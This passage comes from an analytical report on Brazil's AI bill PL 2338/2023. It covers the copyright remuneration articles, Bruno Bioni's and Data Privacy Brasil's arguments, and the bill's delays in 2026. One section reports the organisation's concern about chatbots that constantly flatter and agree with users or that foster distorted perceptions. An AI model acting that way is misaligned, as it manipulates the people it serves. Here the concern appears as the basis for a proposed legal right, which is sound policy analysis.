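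Whether the university must publish a summary depends on what it does with the model. Article 62 contains no exception for exempt research bodies, although Zanatta and Rielli say that the disclosure rule does not apply to them. Gomes's December text defines a developer as someone who builds a system to put it on the market or use it in a service under their own name, even free of charge. A university would probably fit that definition and have to publish a summary if it released its model to the public, but probably not if it kept the model in the laboratory. The text also excludes research and testing before release from most of the law, but copyright law still applies to them.

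That exclusion creates a wider problem because commercial training also takes place before release. The multinational could argue that it has no duty to pay until it launches its product. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, because article 65 expressly covers training, but the senators could have prevented it by writing a clearer exception.

The bill does not specify how much less the start-up should pay the newspaper than the multinational does. Nor does it guarantee the journalists a share, because the money goes to whoever holds the rights. The article published by Wolters Kluwer raised this objection to an earlier draft, saying that authors and artists were unlikely to receive effective and fair payment, and asked lawmakers to distinguish them from the intermediaries who often own their rights. It also warned that the requirements could slow the development of Brazilian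 AI, especially systems that are not generative. These criticisms still apply to the final text, which treats all rights holders alike and makes a company pay even if its system only sorts articles and does not write them.

### Data Privacy Brasil's position and Bioni's record

Zanatta and Rielli, in an analysis for Data Privacy Brasil published between the committee vote and the final vote, called the copyright section one of the "main victories" for civil society, creators, artists, and journalism and audiovisual professionals. They praised its protective language and warned against attempts to delete it. "Victory" is a reasonable description if the section is compared with the jurists' draft, but less apt if it is compared with the April letter, which had asked for prior authorisation.

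Zanatta and Rielli explain the section more than they defend it. They do not discuss the lack of a set payment rate or what happens when negotiations fail. They also say copyright holders may object when a use conflicts with the creator's interests, a condition article 64 does not contain.

The analysis is evidence of the organisation's position, but Bioni did not sign it and it attributes no view on copyright to him. As a co-director he shares some responsibility for what the organisation publishes, but he may not have used the same arguments or the word "victory".

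There is almost no record of Bioni's views on remuneration before the Senate vote. He did not mention copyright in his October 2023 testimony, and the procedural record does not list him as a speaker at the hearings of July and September 2024. He came closest to a position in the 2023 report he co-signed, which counted harm to copyright among the risks of generative models. That view is compatible with a licence, a levy or no payment at all.

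He may have spoken about payment in interviews or at other events, so the lack of comment in these documents does not mean that he had no opinion. The jurists' statement of 2022, which he approved, favoured letting data circulate for machine training without harm to rights holders. Two years later his organisation welcomed a duty to pay them, and these documents do not explain the change.

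## Bioni's replies to industry as the bill moved to the Chamber of Deputies

PL 2338/2023 reached the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025, and its supporters had to argue for it again to a different set of politicians. Bioni's main contribution was an article in the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* that July. He signed it with Laura Schertel Mendes, the jurists' former rapporteur, and Virgilio Almeida, an associate professor at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and former secretary for information technology policy at Brazil's science ministry. The three did not indicate in the article who wrote which part.

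### The case against copying Europe

Bioni and colleagues begin by describing how the technology industry changed its position on AI regulation. In 2023, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and other executives warned the US Congress of "existential risks" and asked for extensive, preventive regulation, including an agency to license AI models worldwide. Two years later, executives took a very different position before Congress, which Bioni and colleagues attribute partly to the industry's alignment with the Trump government.

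The reversal is a reason to discount what these companies say about regulation, but it isn't evidence of what Brazil's rules would cost. The executives had also asked for something different from PL 2338/2023, which mainly regulates uses such as recruitment. The provision closest to their request was the pre-release duty on generative AI, which the senators had dropped. Bioni and colleagues do not ask the Chamber to restore it.

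They then reply to the complaint that Brazil is importing European law. They say the EU's AI Act is more than 200 pages of prescriptive rules that may soon be out of date, and that its supervision is centralised in an AI Office attached to the European Commission and, in Spain, in a new national agency. The Brazilian bill relies on existing sector regulators, which the data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate through a network called SIA. They also cite a warning by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, that rigid rules set in advance may be making Europe less competitive.

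Bioni and colleagues are right about the institutions, but they overstate how much the bill's rules differ from the EU's. The Senate's June 2024 duties for general-purpose models closely followed a European Parliament text, and both the bill and the EU AI Act ban a few uses and add duties for high-risk ones. Bioni and colleagues also say that Brazil regulates AI in context and after harm occurs, yet the bill requires an impact assessment of high-risk systems whether or not they have harmed anyone.

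Their argument from context is better. They say a system that irrigates and fertilises fields would not have to explain its decisions or undergo an impact assessment, while one that decides who receives social assistance would face stricter requirements. Bioni made the same point in 2023, using the examples of a CV filter and a chatbot. This argument rebuts the complaint that the bill treats every developer alike, except on copyright, where Article 65 requires payment whatever the system's risk. The developer of the irrigation system would owe money if it trained the system on protected agronomy manuals. It could argue for a low price because its product hardly competes with the manuals, but it would still have to negotiate.

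Bioni and colleagues also argue that regulation encourages responsible innovation by giving companies legal certainty, as long as the state also supports science and technology. The copyright section again weakens this argument because it leaves the price open. They cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that technology benefits all of society only when rules affirm people's rights. This supports including rights in the law, but the article doesn't estimate what compliance will cost companies.

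### Pix and Goiás

The article's main example is Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. Bioni and colleagues say it came out of a strongly regulated setting where the central bank and financial institutions worked together. They say the bill takes the same approach through co-regulation and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

Pix disproves the blanket claim that regulation kills innovation, but it gives this bill much less support, because the central bank built Pix as well as regulating it. Under PL 2338/2023, regulators would supervise products that private companies build at their own expense and risk. Pix is better evidence for public investment in shared infrastructure, which Juliano Maranhão had recommended to the senators in 2023. The article itself proposes similar measures, namely shared "data spaces" for training AI and support for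 open systems and projects in the public interest. The state could do both without imposing any duty on private developers.

Bioni's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, made the same comparison in *Regulation Won’t Hold Back AI Innovation in Brazil*, an unsigned and undated article. It calls Pix a case of co-regulation and adds that health care, aviation and finance are both highly regulated and highly innovative. It also argues that Brazil's consumer code and data protection law have not harmed the market economy. The data protection law is a closer parallel than Pix because, like the AI bill, it puts duties on private companies, but the organisation gives no figures for investment or new businesses before and after it. The regulated industries do innovate, but the article doesn't show whether they would have innovated more or less under lighter rules.

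Data Privacy Brasil also asked ChatGPT to play a lobbyist opposed to all AI regulation. The chatbot argued that regulation will kill innovation and national entrepreneurship, that the market regulates itself better, and that the people writing the rules don't understand the technology. The organisation found these arguments close to what it often hears from those who want weak rules for high-risk AI. But this is an easy opponent, and the exercise doesn't address the concerns of, for example, a Brazilian start-up that accepts the rules on recruitment but worries about the price of training data.

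Bioni and colleagues also criticised an easy target, the AI law of the state of Goiás, which some people had promoted as an alternative to the federal bill. They object that it puts the rights of developers and operators before those of the people affected. Two of its chapters are about attracting data centres. These suggest that environmental rules may be simplified, but do not clearly guarantee computing capacity for Brazilian industry or universities. The law would be enforced by a unit under the state's government secretariat, where politicians could interfere with its work. Bioni and colleagues compare this approach to Texas's use of deregulation to attract Silicon Valley companies, and warn that a national version would leave Brazil supplying data and natural resources while importing systems unsuited to it.

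The objection about enforcement is the most convincing, since a unit inside the government is badly placed to act against a project the government wants. But even if Goiás is a poor model, PL 2338/2023 may not be a good one. A deputy could want the federal bill's rights and regulators without its copyright section, as Senator Marcos Rogério proposed in 2024. The article does not address that position.

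### Funds for licensing protected works

Near the end of the article, Bioni and colleagues list five improvements they want from the Chamber. Two are the data spaces and the support for open systems. The other three are a stronger role for Cade, the competition authority; a compulsory periodic review of Brazil's AI plan; and funding for digital literacy and for licensing data protected by copyright and intellectual property. The licensing funds are the article's only proposal on copyright. Bioni and colleagues defend the Senate's text in general but do not discuss the remuneration right.

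They do not say who would pay into the funds. The money could come from the federal budget, in which case taxpayers would pay for the licences, or from a levy on AI companies, which would replace many separate negotiations with one collective payment. They also do not say who would receive the licences.

These choices decide whether the proposal would complement the developers' duty to pay or weaken it. Suppose a public fund licensed the Recife newspaper's archive for a shared dataset. If only start-ups and public-interest projects could use the dataset, the multinational would still have to pay the newspaper under article 65, and the fund would help those least able to negotiate. The university could also benefit, because it might no longer need its own subscription to the paywalled part. If the multinational could use the dataset too, public money would cover a payment that article 65 requires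 from the company.

The first reading seems more likely because the rest of the list is about Brazilian research, open systems and monopolies. It would be odd to propose stronger competition enforcement and a subsidy for the largest developers in the same paragraph, though this is still an inference.

The proposal is brief, but it is the clearest sign of Bioni's thinking on payment. Since he wants money set aside for licences, he presumably accepts that some AI training requires them. The broad exception in the jurists' draft might have made such licences unnecessary. But he could support licensing and still favour either a high or a low price, or a duty narrower than the Senate's.

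### Objections at the September 2025 hearings

At the Chamber's hearings in September 2025, Instituto Millenium, a free-market think tank, objected to the cost of the copyright articles and raised an opt-out rule as an alternative, while publishers objected to the research exemption. The culture ministry defended the articles and suggested a tax credit.

Under a pure opt-out rule, developers could use a work free of charge until its owner objected. Article 64 of the bill already lets owners object, so the difference would be that owners who didn't object would go unpaid. The rule would spare a start-up hundreds of negotiations, but authors would have to police the use of their own books, and they may not know that a company is using them. The bill's transparency rule would help them only after their work had been used.

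The research exemption matters most to educational publishers because article 63 covers teaching institutions, which are among their main customers. The exemption's conditions limit publishers' losses, since a publisher would still sell the first copy to a university, though it could not charge for mining it. Publishers have a stronger case where the bill is vague, such as on which institutions count as "linked" to a commercial AI supplier.

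A tax credit for companies that pay rights holders would answer part of Instituto Millenium's objection by passing some of the cost to the Treasury, as a publicly financed licensing fund would. But the developer would still have to negotiate and make the payment before receiving the credit, so article 65 would stay intact, whereas a fund that buys licences directly could take the developer's place.

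Bioni answered none of these points directly. The *Folha* article, published two months earlier, defends regulation in general and addresses the cost of compliance, but not opting out, the research exemption or the cost of copyright payments. The licensing funds are similar to the ministry's idea, but Bioni and his co-authors did not present them as a way to make article 65 cheaper.

### Data Privacy Brasil's proposed amendments

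Also in September, Bioni's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, sent proposed amendments to the special committee handling the bill. *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) lists Bioni, Mariana Rielli and Rafael Zanatta as directors but describes the text as a collective effort by the organisation's researchers. It is therefore an institutional position, for which Bioni shares responsibility as a director, not a personal statement.

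Its seven topic headings cover definitions, fundamental rights, high-risk systems, impact assessments, codes of conduct and data interoperability, the regulators, and a last group that runs from data governance to public security and sustainability. None of them is about copyright. The proposal closest to the dispute over training data is Data Privacy Brasil's request that article 5 give people a right to object when a company uses their personal data to build databases and train AI systems.

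The organisation argues that Brazil's data protection law already contains a right to object, but that this right works badly. It says that X, LinkedIn and Meta changed their terms so they could train on users' data by default, relying on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent. ANPD had declared the right to object essential in its guidance. The organisation thinks ANPD's action had not been enough against several companies doing this at once.

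This right differs from the one in article 64, which belongs to copyright holders. If a photographer posts a portrait of a friend, article 64 would let the photographer forbid its use in training. The amendment would let the friend object too, because her face is personal data, but only the photographer could ask for payment. The two rights could also conflict, for example if the Recife newspaper licensed its archive to a developer and a person named in an old report objected. The proposed wording is a single line and has no rule for such a case.

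Generative AI is more prominent in the submission than it was in Bioni's 2023 testimony. Data Privacy Brasil warns that synthetic text, images, video and audio endanger the integrity of information, and says the bill lacks specific tools against this, such as mandatory labels. But its own amendment to article 5 would require a label only when the information has a commercial or advertising purpose, so it would not cover a fabricated video of a politician. The Senate's general labelling duty might cover such a video, depending on later regulation.

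The organisation also proposes a right not to be manipulated by AI in ways that harm a person's autonomy. It describes three dangers: chatbots that constantly flatter and agree with their users, systems that people mistake for a human companion, and heavy use that pushes vulnerable people towards paranoia or a distorted sense of reality. It says developers would have to design interactive systems to limit the impression of a human personality. Bioni had called cognitive manipulation a non-negotiable risk in his 2023 testimony. The amendment would apply that idea to language models by placing a duty on their developers, whether or not the system is high-risk.

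Part of the submission is in tension with the *Folha* article. In July, Bioni and his co-authors praised a less prescriptive law that leaves much to the sector regulators. Two months later, his organisation asked deputies to remove those regulators' power to set the procedure for impact assessments and to write a minimum method into the statute, with four stages: preparation, risk identification, mitigation and monitoring. Companies would have to record known and foreseeable risks, the likelihood of harm, test results and any remaining risk.

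The organisation argues on practical grounds that if each sector had to wait for its own regulator, some companies would face enforcement months or years after others, and a company acting in good faith might choose a method that the authorities later rejected. This argument fits Bioni's 2023 position that the law should set common minimum standards, but it weakens the contrast with Europe. The organisation also weakens that contrast by modelling its definition of vulnerable groups and its rule on manipulation on the AI Act.

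### The bill in 2026

On 9 June 2026, the president of the Chamber, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote on the bill that week. He said that the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report and that the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The talks matter because the bill has to go back to the Senate if the Chamber amends it.

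A week later Ribeiro asked Congress to prioritise a separate bill on data centre incentives but refused to put them in the AI bill (Sobreira, 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*). His refusal kept out of the bill one feature of the Goiás law that Bioni and his co-authors had criticised. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after the elections.

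Copyright was still under debate on 3 August, when Congress's advisory council on communication discussed the bill as the bill awaited the special committee's report. In Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026), Sérgio Branco, a director of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, argues that developers should be open about their training data because this helps the governance of communication as well as rights holders. He also warns against requirements that would discourage Brazilian companies from developing models. Pix does not address his version of the innovation argument. It is more careful than the one Data Privacy Brasil got from ChatGPT, because Branco accepts transparency and considers the effects of further duties.

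Meanwhile, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a version of another bill, PL 6706/25, that would apply data protection rules to the data AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. That bill would amend Brazil's general internet law, so protection for personal data in training could advance even if PL 2338/2023 did not.

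Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, writes that the AI bill was still stalled in the Chamber on 23 November. The last version that either house had passed was therefore the Senate's text of December 2024, which included a copyright section. Leitão, an opinion columnist, blames a group of deputies allied with the large technology companies. He says the companies want to delay the vote as long as possible, then strip the text of its substance and leave risk classification and copyright to later regulation.

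He offers more evidence of lobbying against a separate bill on competition in digital markets than against the AI bill. In the competition debate, he reports, industry associations distributed letters to deputies, and the deputy Nikolas Ferreira warned of censorship. Bioni's July article replied to the claim that regulation blocks innovation, so it would not help much against an argument about free speech. The competition legislation was delayed, but by 3 December the Chamber had passed a bill to stop large platforms favouring their own products (Vilanova, 2026, *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*), so deputies can evidently overcome this kind of resistance, at least on competition.

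This legislature has little time left. On 2 December, Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before a recess due to begin on the 23rd (Grandi, 2026, *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*). The deputies elected in 2026 take office on 1 February 2027.

Data Privacy Brasil's website also summarises an undated contribution by Bioni to a debate in *MIT Sloan Management Review*. He argues that governance of AI risks should consider both good and bad effects on workers. The summary does not mention PL 2338/2023 or copyright.

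If Leitão is right about the companies' strategy, the argument for flexible regulation in the *Folha* article could work against Bioni and his co-authors. Deputies who wanted to postpone the copyright rules could say they too preferred a less prescriptive law, with the details settled later. The Senate's text already leaves the contents of the training-data summary to regulation. If the Chamber did the same with the duty to pay, rights holders might wait years to be paid. Bioni and his co-authors asked deputies to strengthen the bill, but they did not say whether they would accept a law without a duty to pay.
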